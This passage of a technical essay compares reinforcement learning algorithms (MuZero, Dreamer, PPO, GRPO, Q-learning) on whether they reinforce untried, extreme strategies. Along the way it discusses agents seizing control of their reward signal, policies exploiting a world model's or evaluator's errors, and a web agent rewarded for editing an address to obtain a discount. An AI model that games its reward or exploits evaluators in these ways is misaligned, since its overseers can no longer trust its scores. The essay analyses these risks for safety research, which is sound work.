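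The answer also depends on whether the search uses true scores. With unlimited search, MuZero would converge on the best plan according to its learned model. If the model predicts a reward that doesn't exist, more search can only shift the program's choices further toward that reward. Only real experience can correct the mistake, so the claim that more search removes errors doesn't apply to MuZero.

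Branwen and Turner seem to mean different things by "optimize." AlphaZero optimizes reward in the sense that it chooses the moves that lead to the best result it can compute. The word could also mean that the program would choose the reward signal over the task when the two differ. Chess can't be used to test this, because its rules define both winning and the reward, and the tree contains only board positions, so no branch leads to tampering with the computer that keeps score. AlphaZero is good evidence that search can pursue a true reward very effectively, but poor evidence about whether an agent in the real world would seize control of its reward.

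In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes describes real-world agents that learn a model of the world, a model of reward and a value function from experience, and choose actions that they predict will bring high reward. They can't use the real reward function to evaluate hypothetical situations. MuZero fits this description, but AlphaZero doesn't, because it can look up the true result of an imagined game.

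Byrnes argues that such an agent pursues goals, but that maximizing the reward signal is generally not one of them. Its plans depend on its learned values, which reflect what it was thinking about when past rewards arrived. He gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy feels good, and later learns that certain brain signals accompany the feeling. Learning this doesn't make the child want the signals, because candy already predicts the reward, so the reward brings no surprise that would attach value to anything else.

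Byrnes doesn't rule out that an agent could come to want the reward signal. He thinks a weak drive, in which the agent prefers more reward if other things are equal, is more likely than a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. A commenter agreed with the general point but added that arguments about reward maximizers may still apply to planning agents that people specifically design to maximize reward.

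Whether the agent wants reward or candy matters little for the sampled-behavior argument. Either way, it can compare plans it has never carried out and choose an extreme one because that plan scores high under its learned values.

### Searching for plans that an evaluator overrates

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner argues that a search for highly rated plans will find the evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator might be accurate on nearly every plan and still badly overrate a few strange ones, and a thorough search will choose those. Taking the maximum in Q-learning causes the same problem, but a planner can search far more candidates.

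Hamrick and colleagues took trained MuZero agents and replaced the usual search with breadth-first search, which examines every action in order without using the policy prior. They also gave the search the true simulator, so the value function was the only learned part left. Performance collapsed. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five steps of search are enough to try each action once and choose the one with the highest value, but this did much worse than following the policy without any search.

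Their explanation is that the value function was least accurate for actions the policy rarely took. When the search treated all actions alike, it was likely to find one of these rare actions and overrate it. A perfect simulator didn't help, because it removed errors in predicting the situation after an action but not errors in judging how good that situation was. The finding supports Turner's argument, although the mistakes were ordinary errors in puzzles and games, not elaborate plans to exploit an evaluator.

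AlphaZero's search is partly protected against such errors because it averages values instead of taking the highest, so one inflated estimate among a hundred has a limited effect. A high estimate draws more visits to a move, but the search then examines the positions that follow, and with the true rules this will often reveal that the move is bad. In MuZero, the later predictions come from the same learned model, which may repeat the mistake. The search then relies mainly on the policy prior to avoid plans the evaluator misjudges.

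More search weakens that protection. In the four-move example, an unvisited move needs a prior of about 2 percent to be searched within 800 simulations, but only about 0.1 percent within 80,000. Searching more moves helps the program find better ones if the model and the values are accurate, but otherwise it adds the plans for which they are most likely to be wrong. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, several times what most had used in training, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the normal level.

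## Dreamer: policy gradients on imagined trajectories

Dreamer, a family of algorithms from Danijar Hafner and his coworkers at Google DeepMind, uses its world model only for training, whereas MuZero uses its model before every move. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined trajectories and does no search when acting in the real environment. Murphy calls this background planning.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with the same settings throughout. It has three networks:

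- The world model turns what the agent sees into a compact code. From that code and an action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues.
- The critic rates situations, as PPO's critic does.
- The actor is the policy.

MuZero's hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. Dreamer's latent state must also hold enough information to reconstruct the image the agent saw, and most of DreamerV3's performance depends on this requirement. Dreamer's model can therefore learn how parts of the environment work before the agent has received any reward there, though it can only guess what that reward will be.

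### One round of training

The program takes 16 stretches of 64 steps from a record of the agent's past play and trains the world model to predict them. It then generates an imagined trajectory that starts from a situation in one of those stretches. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the reward and the next situation, and this repeats for 15 steps.

Working backward from the end of the imagined trajectory, the program gives each step a score:

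*R*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + γ [(1 − λ) *v*<sub>t+1</sub> + λ *R*<sub>t+1</sub>]

Here *r* is the predicted reward and *v* is the critic's estimate. The discount γ is 0.997, and λ, which sets how much weight goes to the later imagined steps, is 0.95. The score at the last step is simply the critic's estimate. (The full formula also allows for the chance that the episode ends.)

The actor's update is then, apart from some rescaling and a small bonus for staying random,

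(*R*<sub>t</sub> − *v*<sub>t</sub>) × ∇log π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>)

This is REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline. The critic learns to predict the scores and also trains, with less weight, on the recorded rewards. The actor keeps playing in the real environment and adding to the record.

In Minecraft, 15 steps last three quarters of a second. An agent can easily play for minutes between rewards, so the critic supplies nearly all the score in most imagined trajectories.

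When DreamerV3 acts in the actual environment, it samples from the actor's probabilities "without lookahead planning." Turner's suggested test measures the share of computation that comes from search during play. DreamerV3 scores zero on this test, even though every update to its policy came from imagined trajectories.

Not all versions of Dreamer use REINFORCE. The first, introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), follows the slope of the predicted return back through the world model and into the policy, much as DDPG follows the slope of its critic. This can push the policy toward actions it hasn't sampled, even in imagination. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues found in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) that, for the second version, REINFORCE worked much better on Atari games, while following the slope worked much better on simulated robots. DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE for both.

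### More attempts and a learned score

DreamerV3 trains its policy with a score-function policy gradient, so it reinforces only actions that the policy samples. However, the policy samples these actions in imagined trajectories, and DreamerV3 scores them with predicted returns. The third premise of the sampled-behavior argument, that nothing else in training gives the extreme strategy credit, therefore holds for REINFORCE only when the trajectories are real. With imagined trajectories, the same update can give a strategy credit because of a prediction, even if the strategy was never tried in the real environment.

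In the earlier example, the policy took action D one time in a hundred, and a single good result raised D's probability to about 90 percent. With Dreamer, the same jump could happen before the agent had ever taken D in the environment. This only requires the actor to sample D in an imagined trajectory and the world model or the critic to predict a good result, whether or not the prediction is correct.

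Imagination also gives the program many more chances to sample D. One batch holds 16 × 64, or 1,024, recorded steps. If each step starts an imagined trajectory, as in the second version of Dreamer, one update uses 15,360 imagined steps. The rest of the calculation depends on how often the program trains on each recorded step, which Hafner and colleagues also publish.

| | Minecraft | Simulated robots |
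|---|---|---|
| Real steps per update | 32 | 2 |
| Imagined steps per real step | 480 | 7,680 |
| Imagined trajectories from each recorded situation, on average | 32 | 512 |
| Chance of sampling D at least once as the first action from a given situation | 28% | 99% |

(The robot figures count each choice of action as one step. The last row assumes that D's probability stays at 1 percent.) In Minecraft, the agent trained for 100 million real steps, or about 58 days of play. By this calculation, it also trained on 48 billion imagined steps, or about 76 years of play, in fragments of less than a second each.

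Having 32 or even 512 times as many attempts makes imagination very good at finding uncommon actions, but it helps much less in finding a long, improbable sequence. If the chance of success is one in 50 trillion, the extra attempts barely matter. Imagined trajectories also start from recorded situations and stop after 15 steps, so they cannot reach the end of a long strategy that the agent has never begun.

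DreamerV3 mixes 1 percent of uniform randomness into the actor's probabilities, so every action on a fixed list keeps a minimum probability. A minimum like this would stop the chance of a rare strategy from shrinking forever, as Turner guessed it might. But with 25 possible actions, the minimum is only 0.04 percent for each, and a particular sequence of three actions could still be as rare as one in 16 billion.

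As with MuZero, Dreamer can predict a reward unlike anything in its data only by accident. Such accidents happen especially early in training, when randomly initialized reward and critic networks can predict large rewards. Hafner and colleagues noticed that this delayed learning, so they initialized both networks to predict zero.

If the world model did predict an absurdly large reward, it would affect DreamerV3's update more than GRPO's. GRPO's scaling cancels the size of a lone extreme reward. DreamerV3 instead divides by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, and only when that range is above 1. If 1 percent of the imagined trajectories lead to a predicted million and the rest to almost nothing, the million doesn't affect the range, so its advantage stays enormous. Limits on the size of each update would prevent a sudden large change in the policy, but the prediction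 would still dominate the batch.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 takes no action in the real game until its training ends. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, mouse movements and key presses that contractors had recorded for OpenAI. They wanted it to mine a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

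Training had three phases. The world model first learned to predict the videos. The same network then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a furnace. In the third phase, the policy learned from imagined trajectories that began in recorded situations.

The agents played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each, starting in random worlds with no items. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained a given item. Gemma 3 is a model that Google had already trained on images and text.

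| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows show the same agent before and after imagination training, which had a small effect on easy items and a large effect on hard ones. Learning to predict video helped even more than imagination training, raising the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6 to 16.9 percent before any reinforcement learning. An older imitation agent from OpenAI, which had learned from 270,000 hours of web video, never even made a wooden pickaxe.

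The iron pickaxe figures are much stronger evidence that imagination training works than the diamond result is. A diamond rate of 0.7 percent means seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, and an agent that finds none in 1,000 episodes might still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

The agent seems to have become better at what the players in the recordings were already doing. When it succeeded in making an iron pickaxe, it took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with 17.0 minutes before imagination training. When it found a diamond, it took 20.7 minutes, about as long as an experienced player. It also didn't have to work out the plan, because during the test it was given each task in order from a fixed list of prompts, from collecting ten logs to mining with the iron pickaxe.

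The training method also keeps the policy close to the recordings by penalizing differences from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and it grows steeply for actions the players would hardly ever take. If the imitation policy gives an action a probability of one in a million, the penalty for making that action certain is 20 times as large as for an action that started at 50 percent.

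In most algorithms, a large enough reward would outweigh such a penalty. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of each advantage, so an imagined action that did slightly better than expected is reinforced as strongly as one that did far better. A large predicted reward therefore can't directly offset the penalty on an unusual action, though it can still raise the critic's estimates for the situations that lead to that reward. The penalty also applies to each action separately, and a 60-minute episode contains 72,000 actions, so many small changes could still add up to very different play.

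Another experiment tested whether the world model could predict the effects of actions in places where its training data included no actions. Minecraft has an ordinary world, the Overworld, and two strange ones, the Nether and the End. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on videos of all three but included the players' mouse and keyboard inputs only for the Overworld. On a scale where a model trained without any inputs scores 0 and a model trained with all of them scores 100, its predictions for the other two worlds scored 76 on one measure of image accuracy and 80 on another.

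So a world model can correctly predict the results of an action in a kind of place where the data never show that action, and the credit it gives to untried behavior isn't always a guess. These predictions covered 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, and were evaluated on how the images looked, not on how much reward followed. The model is weaker over longer periods. Human players could complete 14 of the 16 tasks they tried inside it, but its memory covers less than ten seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change into other things.

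### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

When REINFORCE learns from real trajectories, the effect of a lucky result fades because later attempts usually turn out worse and the policy moves back. But if a world model wrongly predicts a good result for an action, it makes the same mistake each time the action appears in an imagined trajectory, so more imagined samples strengthen the action further. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy learns to take advantage of a world model's mistakes.

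Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reported the best-known case in *World Models*. They trained a small policy inside a learned model of a level from the video game Doom, where the player has to survive while monsters throw fireballs. The policy learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some of the imagined games. The conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that in one learned environment the trained policy usually got a perfect score of 2,100, but in the actual game it did worse than a random policy.

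According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this policy was trained with CMA-ES rather than a policy gradient. CMA-ES tries many slightly different versions of the policy's weights and shifts toward the ones that score best. Any method that improves a policy by its score in a learned model can run into the same problem.

The Doom policy partly supports the sampled-behavior argument and partly contradicts it. Training reinforced an odd strategy that had a perfect predicted score, though nobody had tried it in the real game. But the strategy scored well only in the model and didn't work in the real game.

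Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, studied exploitation in a more complicated game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. Kieto trained the policy with PPO entirely inside a learned world model, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, and measured its performance in real games against a standard opponent.

The policy improved until it was winning about 30 of 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. It recovered after resets but collapsed again, and a much lower learning rate didn't help. The imagined rewards were almost useless as a warning. During one collapse, their correlation with real wins was only 0.23, compared with 0.84 for the number of kills in real games and 0.82 for the number of deaths. The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the model gave too much reward for safe activities and the reward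 included a penalty for dying.

The world model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers in its training games, but 1.79 times the actual number in games that the final policy played. He et al. found the same pattern in MuZero, but MuZero's policy prior keeps the search near familiar actions, while each of Dreamer's updates in imagination can move the policy itself further from them.

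Some of the policy's habits matched particular mistakes in the model. Heroes died 42% as often in imagined trajectories as in real games, and in real games the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed. Kieto presents the causal link as an inference and notes that the policy already played in a similar style before the last stage of training.

### Ways to limit exploitation

DreamerV3 can correct errors in its world model because its actor keeps acting in the real environment. If a strategy only looks good in the model, the actor tries it, the result goes into the replay buffer, and training on that result corrects the model. In Minecraft there is one update for every 32 real steps, so errors about common situations shouldn't last long. Errors about situations the agent rarely reaches take longer to correct.

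Kieto tested this correction by training two policies from the same starting point with the same method, one in the original world model and one in a model that had also trained on the policy's recent real games. The first policy won 49.0 percent of its real games and the second won 58.2 percent, averaged over two runs each.

The best policy won 70.2 percent of its games without any resets. Its training combined fresh data with two other changes. Deaths were no longer penalized, and a KL penalty like Dreamer 4's kept the policy close to an earlier version that had done well in real games. That earlier version was replaced only when a new one won more real games. The result is far from mastery, since all the wins came from the side of the map that the game favors, and the standard opponent wins every game from that side when it plays itself. The main training runs weren't repeated, and the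 project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy.

The more usual protection against the model's mistakes is to keep imagined trajectories short. If each predicted step had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious mistake, a 15-step trajectory would be free of serious mistakes 86 percent of the time, but a 1,400-step one only about once in 1.3 million attempts. When a trajectory stops early, the critic has to estimate the rewards that would come later, and it can be wrong too. Kieto's result suggests that long trajectories can work if real games keep correcting the model and the policy.

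Programs that learn from fixed data often subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where the world model is uncertain. One way to measure uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of models with different starting weights, and see how much their predictions differ. For a familiar action, five models might predict rewards of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11. For an untried one, they might predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50. The untried action has the higher average, 11.2 against 10. But if the penalty is one standard deviation of the predictions, the untried action scores about −8 and the familiar one 9.4.

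This nearly restores the third premise, because an untried action earns credit only if the models agree about it. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as in double Q-learning, and the penalty also discourages good untried actions.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game more random than the real one, so that a policy couldn't rely on precise flaws in the model. Policies that did well in the more random version generally did better in the normal game. *PROWL* (2026) uses PPO to train a policy that is rewarded for finding actions whose results a Minecraft world model predicts badly, and then trains the model on what it got wrong. This needs access to the real game, so it would not help a system like Dreamer 4 that has only recordings.

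### Language-model agents in a simulated environment

Researchers have started to train language-model agents in the same way. Training an agent to shop or fill in forms on real websites is slow and expensive, and some of the agent's mistakes, such as deleting an item, are hard to undo. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore built DreamGym, which replaces the environment with a second language model.

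The agent writes an action, such as clicking a button. The second model reads the task, the history and some similar past cases, reasons about what would happen, and writes a description of the next page. It also gives a reward of 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. PPO or GRPO then updates the agent as if this had really happened.

The table gives success rates in the actual environments for agents trained with GRPO, starting from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. WebShop is a simulated online store, ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and WebArena is a set of realistic websites.

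| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Simulated steps only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Simulated steps, then 5,000 real ones | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The second row isn't entirely free of real data, because the simulator itself learned from recorded trajectories. Across three language models and both algorithms, simulated training alone was always somewhat worse than real training on ALFWorld, by 2 to 9 percentage points. It was always better on WebArena, where agents succeeded 9.1 to 14.5 percent of the time instead of 4.8 to 7.3 percent. (The paper's text claims more than 30 percent for WebArena, but its table of results does not support this.)

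The agents probably exploited the simulator's errors only to a limited extent in these tasks, because if they had mainly learned to do that, they would have failed in the actual environments. The simulator's quality still mattered. When Chen and colleagues removed its step-by-step reasoning, the success rate fell from 63.9 to 55.8 percent on WebShop and from 13.3 to 7.3 percent on WebArena.

The agent writes each action that training reinforces, but the results are only simulated. For example, when the agent tries to get a discount by editing a web address, training reinforces the attempt if the simulator predicts that it works.

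A simulator of this kind can also use information from outside its recorded trajectories. A world model trained only on StarCraft games has no information about a glitch that nobody has triggered, but a language model may have been trained on text about security holes in online stores. It could therefore predict, perhaps correctly, that a strategy will succeed even if no agent in the recorded trajectories has tried it. DreamGym's rewards never exceed 1, so such a strategy would earn no more than ordinary success, but a simulator that could predict larger rewards could give it more.

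## One hidden reward, compared across the algorithms

We can count the differences between these methods using a small puzzle, a lock with ten steps and four buttons at each step. The right button leads to the next step, and a wrong one ends the episode with a reward of 1. Ten right presses give a reward of 1,000. The learner can see which step it has reached, but it has no information about the 1,000.

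A policy that presses buttons at random opens the lock on average once every 1,048,576 (4^10) episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it has about a 1 percent chance of opening it at least once.

### Policy gradients on the lock

Suppose REINFORCE starts from the random policy with a baseline of 1. Every failed episode earns 1, so its advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. The first success has an advantage of 999. With a step size of 0.01, this update raises the probability of each correct button from 25 percent to more than 99.9 percent, and the policy then opens the lock almost every time.

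The first success takes just as long with GRPO, because a group of eight failures has no differences to learn from. PPO also changes more slowly after the first success. If its clipping range held exactly, the probability of each right button would rise only from 25 to 30 percent, and the lock would still open only once in about 169,000 episodes. But each further success would again multiply the chance of opening the lock by about six, so all the later waits together would be only about a fifth as long as the first.

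The exact gradient does include the prize, so a program that could compute it would find the code in about 150 updates with a step size of 1. With twenty steps instead of ten, it would need about 76 million updates, because each extra step divides the prize's weight in the sum by four.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this for a chain of *H* steps with four actions at each and a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the right action a probability below one quarter everywhere, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(*H*/4), even though the policy is far from the best one. The theorem's constants are loose, and its bound on the gradient applies only to chains of more than about 560 steps, at which length the bound is around 10^−67. In practice, the gradient estimated from samples would be zero, because random exploration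 would almost never reach the goal.

Starting some episodes partway through, from a saved game or a partial demonstration, can make the reward easier to find. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that exact gradient ascent with a softmax policy eventually reaches the best policy if every situation has some chance of being the starting point. If each episode on the lock began at a random step, a random policy would earn the 1,000 about once in 30 episodes.

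### Optimistic starting values

Q-learning opens the lock quickly or almost never, depending on the initial values in its table. One example is a learner with a step size of 1 and no discount that always presses the button with the highest value and breaks ties in a fixed order.

If all values start at 0, the first wrong press earns 1, which is more than the 0 of every untried button, so the learner repeats that press in every later episode. It never opens the lock unless its first ten presses all happen to be right.

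If all values start at 1,000, a wrong press lowers that button's value to 1. A right press keeps its value of 1,000, because the next step still has a button worth 1,000. The learner therefore never repeats a mistake, and only 30 mistakes are possible. On average it fails 15 times before it opens the lock. SARSA does the same here, because the next action it takes is also the one with the highest value.

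Researchers call these optimistic initial values. Any starting value above 1 would work, because the learner only has to rate untried buttons above the reward it already gets. The second and third premises of the sampled-behavior argument fail for this learner. It gives the first right press a value of 1,000 before ever receiving a reward that large, and it soon tries the whole strategy.

Optimism works well here because a mistake ends the episode at once, which shows the learner which press was wrong. If the lock always accepted ten presses and only then gave a reward of 1 or 1,000, the learner would have to try the combinations one by one. Turner's StarCraft glitch is more like this second lock, because the game continues after a wrong action partway through the 300.

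### What the guarantees promise

The lock resembles an example in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018), which traces it back at least to a 1993 paper. In that version, failures give no reward, so a table that starts at zero stays at zero until the learner happens to complete the whole sequence.

In most problems the same action can turn out well or badly, so a learner shouldn't dismiss an action after one poor result. Jin and colleagues therefore start every value at the highest possible total and add a bonus to each update. The bonus is proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the learner has taken that action in that situation. The first update to each value completely replaces its starting value, so from then on the bonus keeps the values of rarely tried actions high.

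They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps of experience needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows no faster than

*H*⁵ *S* *A* / ε²

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and ε the acceptable shortfall in reward. Doubling the length of the lock multiplies this by about 64, but it multiplies the number of random attempts by about a million.

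Earlier algorithms had similar guarantees. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the first, E³, and *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) simplified it. R-MAX learns a world model that at first predicts the maximum reward for every action in every situation. The agent follows the best plan under this model and corrects it as it sees what happens. On the lock, where one press reveals what a button does, R-MAX would also fail at most 30 times.

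Later researchers have improved these results. According to *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025), the total reward lost to exploration can grow only logarithmically with time if the best action in each situation is clearly better than the others. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats Jin and colleagues' algorithm as one of the most notable ways to add optimism to Q-learning.

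The number of samples in the guarantee grows in proportion to *S*, the number of situations, which makes the guarantee weak for larger problems. The lock has ten situations, one per step, but a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can be in any of about 10^470 situations after 100 tokens, far too many for the guarantee to be useful.

Optimism is also hard to maintain in a neural network. In a table, the learner can lower the value of one wrong button and leave the others at 1,000. In a network with shared weights, the same correction will probably lower the values of untried buttons too, and the optimism may disappear before the learner tries them. DreamerV3's reward predictor starts at zero rather than at the maximum reward that R-MAX assumes for untried actions.

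Optimistic exploration can also be risky outside of puzzles, because optimistic learners come close to trying everything. A wrong action might destroy a real machine instead of just wasting one episode, as a wrong press on the lock does.

### Search and imagined practice on the lock

A planner that has the true rules can simulate all four buttons at each of the ten steps. These 40 simulated presses reveal the code before the planner presses a real button.

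AlphaZero's search would do worse than this, because it doesn't skip branches it has fully explored. Suppose the network rates all positions and buttons equally, so each of the four buttons at a step gets a quarter of the visits. Of 800 simulations, about 200 go through the first correct button, 50 through the second, 12 through the third and 3 through the fourth. A search from the start therefore reaches only around the fifth press.

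Random play gets past the fifth press about once in 1,000 games, and from there the search has roughly an even chance of finding the prize. Training can then raise the network's value for that position, so that a search from the start of the game can lead to the prize. AlphaZero would need one or two thousand real games, compared with about a million for REINFORCE.

A learned model is much less useful. Of 10,000 random episodes, about 2,500 reach the second step, 39 reach the fifth and two reach the seventh. The chance that any of them reaches the tenth is only about 4 percent. Every recorded episode will almost certainly have ended with a reward of 1, so a model that always predicts a final reward of 1 fits the data perfectly. Every plan is worth 1 in that model, no matter how long MuZero searches it or Dreamer practices in it. A neural network's errors could just as easily favor a wrong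 press as the right one.

The model has probably learned the first five or six correct buttons. An agent with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations could use it to go straight to the sixth or seventh step and experiment there. Without that bonus, the agent has no reason to go, because failing at the seventh step earns the same reward as failing at the first. R-MAX also plans in a learned model, but it treats untried presses as if they led to the maximum reward. On this lock, that optimism matters more than whether the algorithm has a world model.

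### A prize that exists only in an estimate

Now suppose that ten right presses pay nothing, but a learned estimate wrongly predicts 1,000.

REINFORCE and GRPO make no such prediction, so they don't train the policy to seek the falsely predicted reward. If the policy completes the code by chance, it gets a reward of 0 instead of the 1 it would have got for failing, and the update makes those presses less likely.

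If the critic overrates a step of the lock, PPO reinforces the presses that lead there only after the policy has reached that step. A random policy reaches the tenth step about once in 262,144 episodes, so overrating that step will rarely affect training. The same policy reaches the second step in a quarter of episodes, so if the critic overrates that one, PPO will reinforce the correct first press until the rewards received correct the critic.

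Q-learning more actively pursues a reward that doesn't exist. We can reuse the table whose values start at 1,000, because optimistic initial values are wrong predictions that a designer makes on purpose. The learner tries button after button and may complete the code, but it never gets a reward above 1. Each episode lowers at least one of the table's 40 values, so the search lasts at most 40 episodes.

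When the planner with the true rules simulates completing the code, it gets no prize. MuZero searches a learned model that wrongly predicts the prize, so it may plan to complete the code, and only real attempts can correct the model. Dreamer can make the whole sequence likely through imagined practice before its first real attempt. DreamerV3 would then try the sequence, get no prize and correct its model. Dreamer 4 couldn't do this because it learns only from recordings.

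| Method | When the prize is real but nobody has received it | When the prize is only a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, GRPO | Finds it after about a million episodes on average | Doesn't pursue it |
| PPO | The same | Pursues overrated steps it has reached, until real results correct the critic |
| Q-learning, values start at 0 | Almost never finds it | Pursues it if the error reaches the values of earlier presses, then corrects it by acting |
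| Q-learning, values start at 1,000 | Finds it after at most 30 failures | Pursues it for at most 40 episodes |
| Q-learning from fixed data | Can't learn about it | May prefer it and never correct the error |
| Exhaustive planning with the true rules | Finds it in 40 simulated presses | Rejects it without a real attempt |
| MuZero, DreamerV3 | Can't rely on their models to find it | May pursue it until real attempts correct the model |

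A learned estimate can therefore make a method pursue a nonexistent reward without helping it find a real one. Only the planner handles both cases correctly without a real attempt, and it needs rules that nobody can write down for most real tasks.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, compared several of these algorithms on a long task in Minecraft. The agent starts with nothing in a random world and has up to 30 minutes per episode. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, plus small rewards and penalties for health. Each algorithm had 100 million steps of play.

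The comparison included PPO, a second policy gradient method called IMPALA, and Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning. The average scores come from the earlier version of the paper.

| Algorithm | Agents that found at least one diamond | Average score per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 9.1 |
| IMPALA | 0% | 7.1 |
| Rainbow | 0% | 6.3 |
| PPO | 0% | 5.1 |

DreamerV3 found diamonds in all ten training runs, so its success wasn't due to one lucky run. But Hafner and colleagues report that at the end of training, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes. If every episode lasted the full 30 minutes, a run would contain about 2,800 episodes, and even at that final rate an agent would find only about eleven diamonds.

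The results are good evidence that DreamerV3 gets further than the other programs with the same amount of play, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from imagined practice. DreamerV3 also reuses its data far more often, which is why PPO trained about ten times faster than DreamerV3. PPO used settings chosen to work well across many tasks, while IMPALA and Rainbow had some tuning for Minecraft.

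The results also don't show that training reinforced diamond mining before any agent had done it. Each run had to find its first diamond in the game itself before the world model had an example of that reward. Until then, imagined practice might have reinforced the last few steps through a lucky prediction, or it might only have made the agent better at getting iron pickaxes, which gave it more chances to find a diamond. The ability to give credit to untried actions didn't determine the ranking either, because Rainbow has this ability and scored below IMPALA.

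The task also differs from the lock because it rewarded each of the 11 items before the diamond, and the diamond earned the same reward as a log. If the lock gave a reward of 1 for every correct press, REINFORCE could learn the code one step at a time.

Minecraft normally contains something very like the lock, but Hafner and colleagues removed it. To break a block, a player has to hold down a button for a few seconds, which can take hundreds of steps. With 25 actions to choose from, a random policy would hold it for 400 steps about once in 10^560 attempts. They judged this impossible to discover without prior knowledge of how people use computers, so they made blocks break within a few steps for every algorithm, including the one with a world model.

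## Which algorithms train today's language models and agents

In published work, developers mostly train language models with score-function policy gradients, the methods for which the sampled-behavior argument holds best. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* that policy-based methods such as PPO and GRPO dominate reinforcement learning for reasoning, while value-based methods remain largely unexplored. They suspect this is because Q-learning-style bootstrapping is less stable at the scale of a language model.

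### What developers disclose

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its models, described its training in unusual detail in its report on DeepSeek-R1 (2025). It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model. Simple programs checked the answers to mathematics and coding problems. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model because a policy can learn to exploit one during a long training run.

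The report also describes a failed attempt to use tree search in the style of AlphaZero. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at every step, far more options than a chess player has, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point. This tended to make the search get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a good value network, which the search needed for guidance. DeepSeek thought search might still improve answers at run time, but it couldn't get the model to keep improving by learning from its own searches.

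Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) that it trained its model without tree search or value functions. Its method compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question, and penalizes moving too far from the previous policy. Alibaba reported in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that it used GRPO.

Alibaba's researchers later introduced group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which reduces how much one lucky success can change the model. PPO and GRPO clip each token separately, while GSPO limits the average change per token over the whole answer, to about 0.04 percent in the published experiments. If that limit held exactly, one batch could make a successful 300-token answer only about 13 percent more likely. PPO's per-token limits allow a far larger increase.

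Closed laboratories disclose less about their training. OpenAI said it trained its o1 reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't name the algorithm, and Anthropic's public descriptions of its models are similarly general. It's reasonable to guess that both companies use some kind of policy gradient, but we can't confirm this from the algorithms used to train open models. Either company could also train agents in simulated environments, as DreamGym does.

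### Reward models and search at run time

For tasks that no program can check, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model scores only answers that the policy has written, so it is still true that nothing else in training gives credit to an untried strategy (the third premise of the argument).

Developers can also use a reward model after training. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes several answers and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the language model uses a strange strategy in one answer in 1,000, and the reward model always rates that strategy highest. With 64 answers, the program will return a strange one about 6 percent of the time. The weights haven't changed, so nothing has been reinforced, but the user sees the behavior about 60 times as often as with a single answer.

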